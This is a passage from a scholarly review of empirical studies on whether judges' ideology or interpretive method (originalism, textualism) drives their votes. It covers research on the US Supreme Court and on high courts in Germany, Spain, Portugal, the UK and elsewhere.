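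Distinguishing method from policy requires cases in which the two conflict, and Fischman and Law argue that it also requires a model with more than one dimension. Suppose a defendant appeals because he could not face his accusers. Judge A votes to reverse out of sympathy for defendants, Judge C votes to reverse because of the constitutional text, and Judge B, who sits between them on the ideological scale, votes to affirm. In a one-dimensional model, the probability of voting to reverse can only rise, fall, or stay level from left to right, so no values of α and β can make both A and C more likely than B to reverse. The model fits this case best with β close to zero, which treats the votes as random, even though this is the one case that shows C's method affecting a vote.

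Some researchers use the text of opinions to identify what issue each case is about, then estimate a separate ideal point for each justice on each issue. This relaxes the assumption of a single scale, but the ideal points still come from votes.

Fischman and Law also doubt that law and ideology are alternatives. A judge might adopt originalism because she expects conservative results from it, or because of a sincere belief about the role of judges in a democracy, which is arguably also a political belief. Where the law gives her discretion, she can follow her politics without disobeying the law. Whether Justice C's score measures "ideology" therefore depends partly on how one defines the word.

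### Deciding which result is conservative

Many studies count how often a justice votes for the liberal or the conservative side instead of using ideal points. They usually rely on Spaeth's Supreme Court Database, which labels the direction of each decision. A ruling for a criminal defendant, for example, normally counts as liberal.

Some decisions are hard to label as liberal or conservative. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the federal government defended its power to ban marijuana that California allowed for medical use. Liberal judges have traditionally supported federal power, but California's policy was the more liberal one. Campaign finance decisions are also hard to label, because striking down a limit on corporate spending protects speech and helps business. Fischman and Law report that William Landes and Richard Posner disputed the database's labels in campaign finance, commercial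 speech, labour law and administrative law.

This creates a second circularity if coders are influenced by who voted for a result. Suppose a coder is unsure how to classify a campaign finance ruling, notices that the conservative justices supported it, and labels it conservative. A researcher who uses the database will then find that conservative justices cast conservative votes in campaign finance cases. Anna Harvey and Michael Woodruff argue that the database suffers from this kind of confirmation bias.

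Harvey had earlier sought a way to label decisions without relying on a coder's judgment. In cases about the constitutionality of federal statutes, she estimated how liberal or conservative each statute was from the voting records of the members of Congress who had supported it. If the database's labels were accurate, decisions striking down liberal statutes should usually be labeled conservative. But the correlation between her measure and the labels was only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Her measure has errors too, since many statutes pass with support from both parties and a case may concern one minor provision. Still, a correlation this low is a reason to check whether a finding holds with different labels.

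Joseph Bafumi and colleagues built a model that inferred the direction of each vote from how the justices lined up, and it agreed with the database more than 95% of the time. This suggests that random errors in the database are rare, but it isn't evidence against confirmation bias, because a coder who took cues from how the justices lined up would also agree with the model.

Martin and Quinn avoid the labelling problem by recording only whether each justice voted to reverse or affirm. Stone asked laypeople about the laws rather than the decisions, without telling them why. This works reasonably well for laws that voters argue about but would be hard to do for a dispute over court procedure.

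### How well the independent measures predict votes

Segal and Cover found a correlation of 0.80 between their scores and justices' votes in civil liberties cases. The scores are based on editorials written before the votes, so the correlation can't be circular in the way that a correlation with Martin-Quinn scores can. It is some of the best evidence for the attitudinal model.

The scores work less well for some earlier justices and in some other areas of law. *Ideological values and the votes of U.S. Supreme Court justices revisited* (Segal, Epstein, Cameron and colleagues, 1995), an update, found strong correlations in both economic and civil liberties cases for justices appointed by presidents from Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush, but weaker results for Roosevelt's and Truman's appointees. Across 29 justices, Martin and Quinn found a correlation of 0.60 in civil liberties cases and only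 0.33 in federalism cases. Epstein and Mershon (1996), in an earlier article also called *Measuring Political Preferences*, advised using the scores only for justices' overall records in civil liberties cases. The scores are presumably weaker in other areas because editorial writers pay more attention to a nominee's views on abortion than on tax.

Fischman and Law compared several measures on divided Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2006. The table gives the pseudo-R², or goodness of fit, for each. A value of 0 means the measure does not help explain the votes, and higher values mean it helps more.

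| Area of law | Appointing party | Segal-Cover | Martin-Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| First Amendment | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Civil rights | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Economic activity | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Judicial power | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Martin-Quinn scores have an unfair advantage in explaining votes because they are calculated partly from those same votes. But they also capture real changes that a score fixed at confirmation misses. In criminal cases that the conservative side won 5–4, Stevens's Segal-Cover score implies that he would vote for the liberal side 41% of the time. Between 1994 and 2004 he did so 94% of the time. Thomas's score implies 30%, but he voted for the liberal side 6% of the time. Martin and Quinn's estimates show Stevens moving left during his career and Thomas moving right.

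All the measures, including the ones based on votes, work much worse in economic and judicial power cases than in criminal cases. Either ideology matters less there, or it matters in ways that a single left-right scale doesn't capture.

Researchers have tried to improve on the editorials without using votes. In *How Will They Vote?*, Cameron and Park combined the editorials with politicians' ideology scores and predicted nominees' later votes much better than earlier measures had. In *A Common-Space Measure of State Supreme Court Ideology*, Bonica and Woodruff (2014) used campaign finance records to place state judges on the same scale as other candidates for office. Epstein and colleagues recommend surveying experts, who could rate less prominent judges and update their ratings every year. However, experts who follow a court know how its judges vote, so their ratings could reintroduce the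 circularity.

A measure of ideology that doesn't use votes may still partly measure interpretive method. Editorials describe how nominees read the Constitution often enough that Rutkowski, in *Constitutional Interpretation Styles of US Supreme Court Justices*, could use them to classify justices by interpretive style. If an editorial writer calls a nominee conservative because she is an originalist, her Segal-Cover score partly measures her originalism. Measures based on judges' speeches and articles have the same problem. Donations and past work for a party are less affected by it, but not every judge has a record of them.

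### Comparing judges on similar cases

Federal courts of appeals usually assign cases at random to panels of three judges, so researchers can compare judges who heard similar cases. Fischman and Law analysed all 1,892 asylum appeals that ordinary panels of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided from 1992 to 2001. Republican appointees voted for the asylum seeker 12% of the time and Democratic appointees 25%. Votes also varied with a judge's colleagues, as judges on panels of three Republican appointees voted for the asylum seeker 6% of the time and those on panels of three Democratic appointees 35%.

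Fischman and Law found a much wider range when they estimated each judge's tendencies from votes instead of party. The predicted chance of a vote for asylum ran from 1% near the conservative end to 57% near the liberal end. Some judges' estimated tendencies differed greatly from what their appointment suggested. The model predicted that, voting without regard to their colleagues, John Noonan, a Reagan appointee, would favour 61% of asylum seekers and Jerome Farris, a Carter appointee, would favour 2%.

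Cases were assigned to judges by chance, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The gaps show that the same body of law left room for very different results depending on the judge, but not why the judges differed. As Fischman and Law note, a judge may favour asylum seekers because she sympathizes with immigrants, reads the asylum statutes broadly, or distrusts the agency that turned them down. Researchers can test whether a method narrows the gap between Republican and Democratic appointees without knowing which explanation is right, by comparing the gap with and without the method. But anyone who claims that the judges voted on policy and added the legal reasons afterwards has to rule out the other two explanations.

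## Justices' interpretive arguments compared with their votes

Researchers have compared justices' votes with the arguments from text and history that lawyers make in briefs before the vote, the sources justices cite in opinions afterwards, and journalists' descriptions of nominees' interpretive methods. If a method constrains ideology, a justice who follows it should sometimes side with a party she would normally oppose, because that party has the better argument under the method. Most of these researchers found little sign of this, but their designs make it hard to tell whether the method fails to constrain judges or judges don't follow it.

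### Arguments in the briefs

In 1964 Harold Spaeth tested whether Justice Felix Frankfurter deserved his reputation for deferring to other branches of government. Over seven terms Frankfurter voted to uphold 60% of the decisions of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. But he voted to uphold 88% of the decisions against unions and only 29% of those for them, so Spaeth concluded that he was an economic conservative and not a restrained judge.

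Howard and Segal (2002), in *An Original Look at Originalism*, applied the same test to arguments about text and intent. They read the briefs in 895 cases from eight terms between 1979 and 1994 and recorded whether either side claimed support from the plain meaning of the statute or constitutional clause, and whether either side claimed support from the intent of the people who wrote it. They assumed that lawyers make such arguments whenever they plausibly can. A justice who follows the text should then vote for the liberal side more often when only the liberal side claims the text than when only the conservative side does.

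The table shows how often eight justices voted for the liberal side, worked out from Howard and Segal's figures.

| Justice | Only conservatives claim the text | Only liberals claim the text | Only conservatives claim intent | Only liberals claim intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | 77% | 78% | 73% | 79% |
| Brennan | 72% | 76% | 75% | 81% |
| Stevens | 60% | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Kennedy | 46% | 53% | 49% | 40% |
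| Scalia | 46% | 45% | 44% | 34% |
| Thomas | 39% | 48% | 39% | 30% |
| Rehnquist | 27% | 29% | 34% | 29% |
| Burger | 26% | 43% | 36% | 43% |

Most of these justices voted much the same way whichever side argued that the text supported it. Burger is the main exception. Thomas's nine-point difference could easily be chance, since it rests on 33 cases of one kind and 42 of the other. The liberals were no more responsive to textual arguments than the conservatives. Brennan and Marshall voted for the liberal side about three-quarters of the time, whichever side made the textual argument.

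Howard and Segal then pooled 7,850 votes and controlled for each justice's ideology score. Their estimates imply that moving from the strongest textual claim for the other side to the strongest for the appealing party raised the appealing party's chance of winning a justice's vote by about 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An appealing party on the liberal side had a chance about 39 points higher than one on the conservative side with the most liberal justices, and about 23 points lower with the most conservative.

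Claims in briefs are a crude measure of which side has the better argument, because lawyers say the plain meaning supports them even when their case for it is weak. In 179 cases, both sides claimed the intent of the lawmakers, and Howard and Segal scored these cases as balanced even if one side's evidence was much better. Errors like these make real effects look smaller, so a justice could follow the text closely and still show only a weak response to claims about it.

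A more specific problem is that the measure of intent combines appeals to a statute's legislative history with appeals to the framers of the Constitution. Scalia, a textualist, rejected legislative history, so he was following his method when he voted against a liberal party that cited a committee report. The intent figures are a fairer test of justices like Brennan, who used legislative history, but he did not follow it when conservative parties cited it either.

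One pattern in the data fits the idea that textualism constrains judges. Scalia and Thomas supported liberal parties more often when those parties made textual claims, and supported conservative parties less often when they did. Ideology therefore predicted the two justices' votes less well when a party had made a textual claim. Howard and Segal noticed the result for liberal parties only after looking at the data, and they say it needs testing on new cases. The overall pattern might also have nothing to do with interpretive method, if lawyers argue about plain meaning mostly in disputes over technical statutes that few people have political feelings about.

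### Historical sources in opinions

Cross (2013), in *The Failed Promise of Originalism*, studied what justices cited rather than what lawyers argued. He tracked citations from 1952 onward to five sources: the records of the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the *Federalist* essays, the state ratification debates, dictionaries, and the Declaration of Independence. For each justice who had cited such sources in at least thirty cases, he compared the share of liberal votes in cases where the justice cited them with the share in cases where the justice did not. He found little difference and concluded that justices can use originalism to legitimize whatever decision they want.

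Many readers treated Cross's book as proof, including some originalists, who began to look for other reasons to defend their theory. But in *The Constraint of History*, Updike Toler and Capodilupo (2023) point out that Cross attributed the differences he saw to random variation without running a statistical test. They also object that he treated anyone who cited these sources often enough as an originalist, including justices who left the Court before the word existed.

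Citations are a poor guide to who is an originalist. In an undergraduate thesis, *Originalism, and its Effects on Judicial Decision-Making and the Attitudinal Model*, Dara (2011) scored nine justices by the share of originalist reasons in their majority opinions. Scalia came fifth, behind Stephen Breyer and Anthony Kennedy, who had both criticized originalism. A majority opinion has to satisfy the other justices who join it, which may be why Scalia's contained fewer originalist reasons than his reputation suggests.

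Updike Toler and Capodilupo studied all 201 cases since 1937 in which an opinion mentioned the Constitutional Convention. They distinguished primary sources, such as James Madison's notes of the debates, from secondary ones, such as modern scholarship and earlier Supreme Court decisions. Justices who cited secondary sources were more likely to vote against their usual politics, even when ideology was held constant. When justices relied only on primary sources, conservatives voted more conservatively and liberals more liberally.

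One proposed explanation is that Madison's notes become thin in the second half of the Convention, when the delegates settled many of the details that now matter in court. Another is that isolated documents are easier to manipulate than an account that has already put them together.

The result is awkward for originalists, who want judges to go back to the original documents. It may not show that history constrains judges at all, because most of the secondary sources were earlier decisions in which the Court had described the Convention. A justice who cites such a decision relies on precedent as well as history, so the result fits Scalia's view no better than it fits Strauss's view that precedent is what restrains judges.

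The two studies also disagree about what would count as constraint. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), a unanimous Court held that the federal government could send state militias abroad without declaring a national emergency, and Stevens's opinion cited the Convention. Researchers usually code a ruling for federal power as liberal. Under Cross's definition, history could have constrained Scalia in this case but not Stevens, because only Scalia voted against his politics. Updike Toler and Capodilupo reply that all nine justices may have followed the history. Counting unexpected votes does miss cases in which a method and a justice's politics agree, but in those cases the vote gives no evidence of which one the justice followed.

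### Textualism in workplace cases

James Brudney and Lawrence Baum's *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?* (2026) tests the promise that Scalia and Garner made for textualism in *Reading Law*. Brudney and Baum analysed more than 660 decisions from 1969 to 2024 about labour and employment statutes. These cases make up about a quarter of the Court's work on statutes. They suit the question well because the worker or the union is usually easy to identify as the liberal side, and because the Court kept hearing the same kind of dispute while its interpretive method changed.

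The change was large, according to the review in Jotwell. The table gives the share of majority opinions that used each source. Language canons are rules of thumb about wording, such as the rule that a general term at the end of a list covers only things like the ones before it.

| Source | 1969–1976 terms | 2014–2023 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| Language canons | 14.6% | 47.2% |
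| Legislative history | 48.5% | 13.9% |
| Statutory purpose | 84.5% | 45.8% |

These figures show that justices now write their opinions differently, as Fish would expect. To find out whether the decisions changed too, Brudney and Baum checked whether the justice who wrote each majority opinion had reached the result her ideology would predict. For a conservative, that is usually a ruling for the employer, and for a liberal, a ruling for the worker. They then compared opinions that used a given tool with opinions that did not.

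| Tool and author | Burger Court (1969–1986) | Rehnquist and Roberts Courts (since 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning, conservative author | No sign of constraint | Expected results more common |
| Ordinary meaning, liberal author | Expected results less common | Expected results more common |
| Legislative history, conservative author | Expected results much less common | Expected results more common |
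| Legislative history, liberal author | Expected results less common | Little difference |

Since 1986, both liberal and conservative justices have reached the results expected from their ideology more often in opinions that relied on ordinary meaning. If relying on ordinary meaning had restrained them, those results should have been less common in such opinions. The pattern is hard to explain by the wording of workplace statutes happening to favour employers. Honest textualists in both camps would then rule for employers more often, but liberal justices who relied on ordinary meaning ruled for workers more often.

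During the Burger years, conservative justices who used legislative history in their opinions were much more likely to reach results that conservatives would not have wanted. Textualists would predict the reverse. Scalia and Garner, for example, wrote that legislative history "has something for everyone". The pattern later disappeared. Brudney and Baum suggest that the textualists' complaint became a self-fulfilling prophecy, because justices who consider legislative history easy to manipulate may cite it only when it helps them.

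### Choosing the sources after the vote

A justice writes her opinion after she has voted, and she can pick her sources to suit the result. This could produce Brudney and Baum's findings even if the sources never influenced a vote.

Suppose a conservative justice writes 100 majority opinions, 70 for employers and 30 for workers, and pays no attention to legislative history when he votes. His rulings for workers surprise his usual allies, so he defends those rulings more thoroughly and cites legislative history in 15 of them. He cites it in only 14 of his rulings for employers. Of the 29 opinions that cite legislative history, 14 favor employers, or 48%. Of the 71 that don't, 56 favor employers, or 79%. A researcher who found this 31-point gap might conclude that legislative history had restrained him, although it changed none of his votes.

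The same objection applies to ordinary meaning. A liberal who writes for the majority on a conservative Court needs conservative votes, and a textual argument is a good way to win them for a pro-worker ruling. Ordinary meaning would then appear more often in her liberal opinions because of whom she had to persuade. So the finding is weak evidence that textualism gives justices more freedom to follow their politics. But the objection does little to support Scalia and Garner, since it only explains why textualism might look worse than it is and gives no reason to think it restrains anyone.

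Howard and Segal's design avoids this problem because the lawyers made their arguments before the justices voted. Howard and Segal also found that the justices barely responded to those arguments, so the timing of citations alone is less likely to explain the lack of constraint in Brudney and Baum's results.

*Reconsidering Substantive Canons* offers some evidence on the other side. Substantive canons are presumptions based on policy, such as the rule that an unclear criminal statute should favour the defendant, and critics have often said that they let judges read their own preferences into a law. According to the paper, conservative justices on the Roberts Court used them to support liberal results as often, or nearly as often, as conservative ones. If the justices had used the canons only as cover for their preferences, one would expect them to cite the canons mostly for conservative results.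 But these citations also came after the vote, so the justices may have reached the liberal results for other reasons.

### Majority and dissent side by side

Brudney and Baum also read opinions closely to find out why textualism did not restrain the justices. They examined Burger Court decisions in which both the majority and the main dissent relied on legislative history, and Roberts Court decisions in which both relied on ordinary meaning. In each set, the justices sometimes disagreed about what the same passage meant and sometimes about which passages mattered. Brudney and Baum conclude that ordinary meaning leaves judges as much discretion as legislative history does, both in choosing passages and in interpreting them.

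*Faces of Formalism* discusses two well-known cases that show how these disagreements arise. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court had to decide whether a ban on firing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender workers. In all three opinions, the justices claimed to follow the original public meaning of the same few words and accused the other side of doing it badly. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the question was whether the Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco as a drug. The statute's definition of "drug", read literally, covered tobacco. But Scalia and Thomas joined an opinion that gave more weight to the structure of the whole statute and to other laws about tobacco, and concluded that the agency had no such power.

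Textualism does not settle how much weight a definition should get relative to the rest of statutory law, so justices on either side of the tobacco case could reach their conclusions without misreading the text. Eskridge and colleagues list at least twelve such kinds of choices that textualists face in hard cases.

Pairs of opposing opinions can show that a method leaves room for disagreement, but not how often it does. Brudney and Baum could pair opinions only in cases where the justices had divided, so their pairs would leave out any cases where textualism had produced agreement, however many there were. *Bostock* also gives only partial support to the view that politics determines votes where the method leaves room for disagreement. The four liberals voted as expected, but the conservatives split, with Neil Gorsuch and John Roberts in the majority and the other three in dissent.

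### Justices known for a method

Rutkowski avoided the problem of citations by classifying justices before they voted on the Court. He assigned a nominee an interpretive style if editorials in at least three of four newspapers attributed that style to her. He then examined 3,793 votes in 341 cases from 1946 to 2017 about the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The table shows the estimated chance that a justice of each style would vote for the government, with ideology scores and experience as a prosecutor held constant.

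| Style | Chance of a vote for the government |
|---|---|
| Original intent | 69% |
| Other originalist | 68% |
| Textualist | 63% |
| Living document | 39% |
| Other progressive | 29% |

Of the results in these studies, only these show a justice's professed method making a large difference to votes after controlling for ideology. If the method caused the difference, it widened the ideological gap by pushing conservatives further towards the police and liberals further towards defendants.

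The results give reason to doubt that method was the cause. Drawing on legal scholarship, Rutkowski expected different kinds of originalists to disagree. On one account, the framers worried about vague warrants and accepted searches without any warrant, so a justice who follows their intentions should usually side with the police. A justice who follows the text can ask whether a search was reasonable, and should side with defendants more often. But the difference between 69% and 63% was not statistically significant. The two methods led to about the same results, as one would expect if the labels mostly reflected the justices' politics.

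The labels are also rough. Rutkowski's "other originalists" include Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion establishing a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). The ideology scores come from editorials too, so a nominee's score can understate how conservative he is while the word "originalist" in the same editorial reflects the conservatism the score missed. The analysis would then attribute an effect of ideology to interpretive style. Rutkowski checked that style and ideology did not overlap too much to estimate separately, but that check does not detect errors in the ideology score. He also says that higher scores mean a more conservative justice, but his estimate makes sense only if they mean a more liberal one.

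### Whether the method failed or the judges did

Clarence Thomas, the justice who most consistently professes originalism, also has the most consistently conservative record. Dorf on Law describes a general pattern in which justices who commit more firmly to originalism vote more conservatively, and takes this as evidence that originalism does not constrain them.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does originalism constrain conservative judges?* summarizes Solum's reply that this argument confuses determinacy, constraint and compliance. A method is determinate if it gives definite answers, it constrains if judges who follow it are bound by those answers, and judges comply if they do follow it. A speed limit of 55 is determinate even on a road where everyone drives at 70. If an honest originalist would vote less conservatively than Scalia and Thomas did, Solum argues, then the complaint is that they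 did not comply with originalism, which is not evidence of how much it would restrain a judge who did.

Solum's distinction does little to support the promise that originalism would keep judges' politics out of their decisions, because that promise was about how real judges would behave. If even the best-known originalists didn't comply, a president who appoints more originalists can't expect much restraint from them. Solum also objects to generalizing from two justices and five cases. That is a fair criticism of the data in the exchange, but the studies by Howard and Segal and by Brudney and Baum used far larger samples.

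Von Boehm-Bezing and Trinn, in *Picking principles* (2026), tested compliance more directly by analysing 52 opinions that five self-described originalists wrote or joined between 2005 and 2022. They found that the justices invoked originalism inconsistently and voted ideologically when it was clear what their politics favoured. They conclude that originalism serves to make ideological decisions look legitimate. But the 52 opinions are a small share of those the justices wrote or joined in that period, and a justice who joins an opinion may accept its result without agreeing with all its reasoning. Without a similar analysis of liberal justices, the study also can't show that originalists are less consistent than other justices.

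Solum also argues that originalists on the Supreme Court sometimes have to compromise with colleagues who reject their method. Kimble's *Originalism and Textualism in Action* responds with evidence from the Michigan Supreme Court, where textualists didn't have to compromise because those nominated or appointed by Republicans held the majority for almost all of the years from 2000 to 2015. The court overruled its own precedents in 96 cases during that period. Of the 81 cases Kimble could classify, 78 (96%) made the law less favorable to civil plaintiffs or criminal defendants.

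This number is striking, but a court chooses which precedents to overrule. If earlier judges had stretched statutes in favour of plaintiffs and criminal defendants, a sincere textualist who corrected their mistakes would also produce a lopsided list. Kimble replies that correcting such a tilt would itself be a policy aim, but a judge can correct misreadings one at a time without caring who benefits. More persuasively, Kimble examined four of the overruled decisions and found the disputed language much less clear than the textualists had said. It also seems unlikely that over many decades earlier courts almost never misread a statute in favour of an insurer or a prosecutor. Counting all the court's decisions, not only its overrulings, would help settle the matter.

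None of this evidence shows how the same justice would have voted with a different method. A method may have constrained a justice with a conservative record if the justice would otherwise have voted even more conservatively. Howard and Segal's results allow a rough look at this. With the arguments in the briefs held constant, Scalia was 25 points more likely to vote for a conservative party that brought an appeal than for a liberal one. The difference was 33 points for Thomas and 41 for Rehnquist. The liberal justices Brennan and Marshall favored liberal parties by larger margins, 48 and 52 points.

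Scalia had the most conservative ideology score of any justice in the study, yet his votes were less lopsided than Rehnquist's, and an originalist could credit his method for that. But Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, who were less committed to any one method, had smaller differences than Scalia, at about 17 and 14 points. The obvious explanation is that they were more moderate. Determining how much of Scalia's record was due to originalism would require a justice with his politics and a different method, or cases in which his method and his politics favored opposite results, such as the criminal cases Rachel Barkow studied.

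## Ideological voting on courts outside the United States

Justices of the US Supreme Court divide both over originalism and along party lines, so it is hard to tell from that court alone whether the dispute over method widens the political split. Judges on most other high courts do not divide over originalism. If those with opposing politics still reach different results, ideological voting does not depend on that dispute. American history already suggests this, since Frankfurter's votes in labour cases were lopsided before originalism became a movement. If judges elsewhere mostly agree, a shared method may restrain them, but their agreement could also result from how they were selected, who sits with them, or whether their votes are public.

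Epstein points out in *How Institutions Structure Judicial Behaviour* that institutions matter even in the attitudinal model, because Segal and Spaeth designed it for judges with life tenure and control over their docket. Judges on the constitutional courts of Germany and Spain serve fixed terms, so they do not meet the first condition.

### Germany's party nominees

German parties openly choose the justices of the Federal Constitutional Court, which often overrules governments and legislatures. In 2022, for example, it struck down a ban on wind turbines in forests. Its sixteen justices sit in two senates of eight. By convention, left-wing parties nominate half of each senate and right-wing parties the other half, but every candidate needs a two-thirds majority and so must be acceptable to both sides. Justices serve for at most twelve years. Chambers of three justices decide most cases and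 must be unanimous.

Germany's Constitutional Court almost never discloses individual votes. Only 66 of the 8,194 rulings it posted online between 1998 and 2022 came with a dissent. Engel (2024), in *The German Constitutional Court*, therefore compared panels instead of judges. He used party manifestos to predict which applicants each party would favour. The Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Free Democrats (FDP), for instance, should sympathize with businesses, while the Greens, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the FDP should sympathize with prisoners. Applicants won 39% of decisions on the merits when parties expected to favour them had nominated most of the panel, and 44% in other cases. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the attitudinal model predicts.

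Panels that hear different cases may not be comparable, so Engel also studied changes in panel membership that happened for reasons that had little to do with politics. For example, Justice Bryde, a Green nominee, sat with an SPD nominee and an FDP nominee until November 2004, when a CDU nominee replaced the SPD one. This moved him from the majority to the minority in disputes that split left from right. Engel compared the ten or twenty decisions before and after each of 65 such changes and found no effect on the merits. The only significant effect was on procedural requests, and it appeared only in his largest sample.

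His measure of what parties want is rough. It groups professional matters with business ones, so a complaint from a nurse who had lost her licence could count as one that business-friendly parties would support. As with Howard and Segal's coding of briefs, such errors make real effects look smaller.

The nominating party did matter for preliminary injunctions, which protect the applicant until the court decides. Engel's estimates imply that a panel of only CDU nominees would grant 10% of requests, compared with 38% for Green nominees, 48% for SPD nominees and 79% for FDP nominees. These numbers are extrapolations, because panels with only one party's nominees are very rare. They still suggest that the parties' nominees differ, but not along left-right lines, since the parties with the lowest and highest rates, the CDU and the FDP, both belong to the right-wing camp. Engel interprets the gap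 as a difference in how active the justices think the court should be.

Christoph Hönnige had earlier found clearer evidence of political influence. As Engel recounts, Hönnige studied 93 senate decisions on challenges to statutes and on disputes between the federal government and the states. The political opposition was more likely to win when its views were closer to those of the pivotal justice, whose vote would decide the case if the senate split along left-right lines. Political parties had a direct stake in many of these cases, whereas about 90% of Engel's cases were complaints from individuals and companies. Both results could be right if party matters mainly in cases where political parties have a direct stake.

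### What secret votes can hide

Dissents are rare in Germany, but researchers sometimes use them to look for partisan voting, with mixed results. Jäger found no link between dissents and the parties that had nominated the justices from 1971 to 1986. Engst, Gschwend and colleagues found that justices largely grouped by party from 2008 to 2011, but not in the following years. Neither study includes private disagreement by justices who signed the ruling anyway.

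Comparing panels does not solve this problem. Suppose left-wing nominees would grant 30 of 100 complaints, and right-wing nominees would grant only 10 of those 30. Suppose also that a chamber turns down any complaint on which its members disagree, because the full senate has no time to hear it. A chamber with two left-wing nominees and one right-wing nominee then grants 10 complaints, and so does a chamber with the opposite balance. A researcher who compares the two chambers finds no difference, although the judges disagree about 20 of the 100 complaints.

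In this example, an applicant gets the same result whichever chamber hears her complaint. The unanimity rule removes the effect of the judges' politics on outcomes without changing what any judge thinks the law requires.

The full senates decide by majority, so a gap should be easier to see there. Engel found none in 680 senate cases, but his estimates were imprecise. In *Piercing the Veil of the Panel*, Engel (2026) instead studied the one justice who prepares each case. She drafts a proposal for her colleagues and writes the final opinion, so her politics should show up even in a unanimous ruling. The court usually keeps her identity secret but publishes which subjects each justice handles, so Engel used a dictionary of keywords, and a language model for the doubtful cases, to infer who had prepared each ruling. This method was right in 78% of the cases where the court had revealed the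 name. The preferences of the party that had nominated the preparing justice helped explain whether the court granted preliminary injunctions, but not who won on the merits.

This makes a large hidden effect less likely, though the justice who prepares a case still needs her colleagues' agreement, and the wrong guesses make any real effect look smaller. The data also leave out most complaints, because the court disposes of them without giving reasons. Former clerks told Engel that the court usually did this to save time, and none suggested a partisan motive.

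### Spain and Portugal

Spain's Constitutional Court has twelve judges, who serve nine-year terms, and it publishes their votes. The two chambers of parliament choose eight of the judges by three-fifths majorities. In *Judging Under Political Pressure*, Garoupa, Gomez-Pomar and Grembi (2010) analysed 3,402 votes in 297 decisions from 1980 to 2006. Politicians or the state ombudsman had brought all the cases, and most concerned the division of power between Madrid and the regions. A vote counted as serving the judge's party if, for example, she voted to uphold a national law that the party had supported in parliament.

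About two-thirds of the Spanish decisions that Garoupa and colleagues studied were unanimous, and judges voted in their party's interest only 52% of the time. But the estimated chance of such a vote was about 33 percentage points higher when the judge's own party had brought the challenge at the national level, and about 16 points lower when a nationalist party, such as those of Catalonia and the Basque Country, had brought it. Garoupa and colleagues conclude that ideology matters but that a civil-law tradition of consensus limits its effect.

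The 33-point figure probably overstates the influence of party. If judges ignored party altogether and voted to strike down 60% of the laws that one party passed and the other challenged, judges from the challenging party would still seem to side with their party 60% of the time, and judges from the other party 40% of the time. The coding alone would produce that 20-point difference. According to Garoupa and colleagues, 60% of the votes in their data were against the law. They also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, and found that judges were only slightly more likely to vote against a law when their own party had challenged it. They think this comparison understates the effect, because the other cases include those brought by nationalist parties. The true effect may lie between the two estimates.

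*Judicial Independence and Party Politics in the Kelsenian Constitutional Courts* (Amaral-Garcia, Garoupa and Grembi, 2009) found that Portuguese constitutional judges' votes depended on their party affiliation and on whether their party was in government. Pressure from colleagues also affected their votes. A 1997 reform meant to make the judges more independent had no robust effect on how they voted.

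Politics seems to matter in some kinds of case even among career judges, who rise through the judiciary and might be expected to be less political. The evidence comes from Spain's Supreme Court, which is separate from its Constitutional Court. *Political Influence and Career Judges* (Garoupa, Gili and Gómez-Pomar, 2012) found that judges hearing challenges to administrative decisions did not align strongly with parties and tended to avoid dissent. But *Ideology and Career Judges* (Garoupa, Segura and Gómez-Pomar, 2022) found that in labour appeals from 2010 to 2020, judges' conservative or progressive affiliation was a good predictor of whether the employer or the employee won. Judges on the same court have similar training and presumably similar methods, so neither easily explains why politics shows up in labour law and much less in administrative law. Under the attitudinal model, the simple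 explanation is that conservatives and progressives disagree more about workers' rights than about most administrative disputes.

### Five common-law courts and Norway

Benjamin Alarie and Andrew Green's *Commitment and Cooperation on High Courts* (2017) compares five courts with similar legal traditions, mostly using decisions from about 1970 to the early 2000s. The table is based on Epstein's review of the book.

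| Country | Who chooses the justices | Cases with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President and Senate, in an openly political process | About 60% |
| Australia | The executive, in a less political process | About 40% |
| Canada | The executive, in a less political process | About 20% |
| United Kingdom | The executive in the period studied, now an independent commission | Few |
| India | In effect, the sitting justices | Under 5% |

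Alarie and Green found that American justices' votes were much further apart ideologically than those of Canadian or Australian justices. Ideology affected votes consistently across areas of law in the United States, but almost unpredictably in India. They conclude that political appointments result in more political judges.

Australia's High Court is the most informative of these courts because its justices dissent often but split along ideological lines much less than American justices do. A habit of hiding disagreement therefore can't explain the difference. Australian justices must either disagree less about politics or disagree more often for other reasons.

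The United States has the most political appointments of the five countries, but it also has the fiercest dispute over originalism, and its justices have no retirement age. Any of these differences could explain why it stands out, and with only five countries it is hard to tell which one matters.

British evidence shows that a political divide can exist even on a court whose appointments are much less political. In *A Court of Specialists*, Hanretty (2020) estimated the positions of UK Supreme Court justices from their disagreements. Lady Hale and Lord Kerr were at one end, and Lords Brown, Rodger and Sumption were at the other. After reading the cases that separated the two groups, Hanretty concluded that the divide was between left and right. He had earlier argued that nobody could place the Law Lords, the judges of the UK's previous highest court, on a political scale from their votes.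 ICLR's *Book review* quotes him admitting that the new result contradicted his published research.

According to the summary of *A Court of Specialists*, however, the divisions between experts in different areas of law were much more marked than the political ones. Judges join the court as specialists in, say, family or commercial law, and colleagues from other fields seldom disagree with them on cases in their specialty. This fits Llewellyn's view of judging as a craft, though a judge who defers to a colleague's expertise may not have used the same method to reach the same conclusion.

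In Norway, where about 20% of Supreme Court cases have a dissent, Epstein reports that Gunnar Grendstad, William Shaffer and Eric Waltenburg found justices appointed by social democratic governments significantly more likely than other governments' appointees to side with litigants pursuing a public economic interest. Like the British result, this shows that political differences can affect judges' votes without an American-style fight over originalism.

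### Appointment rules and dockets

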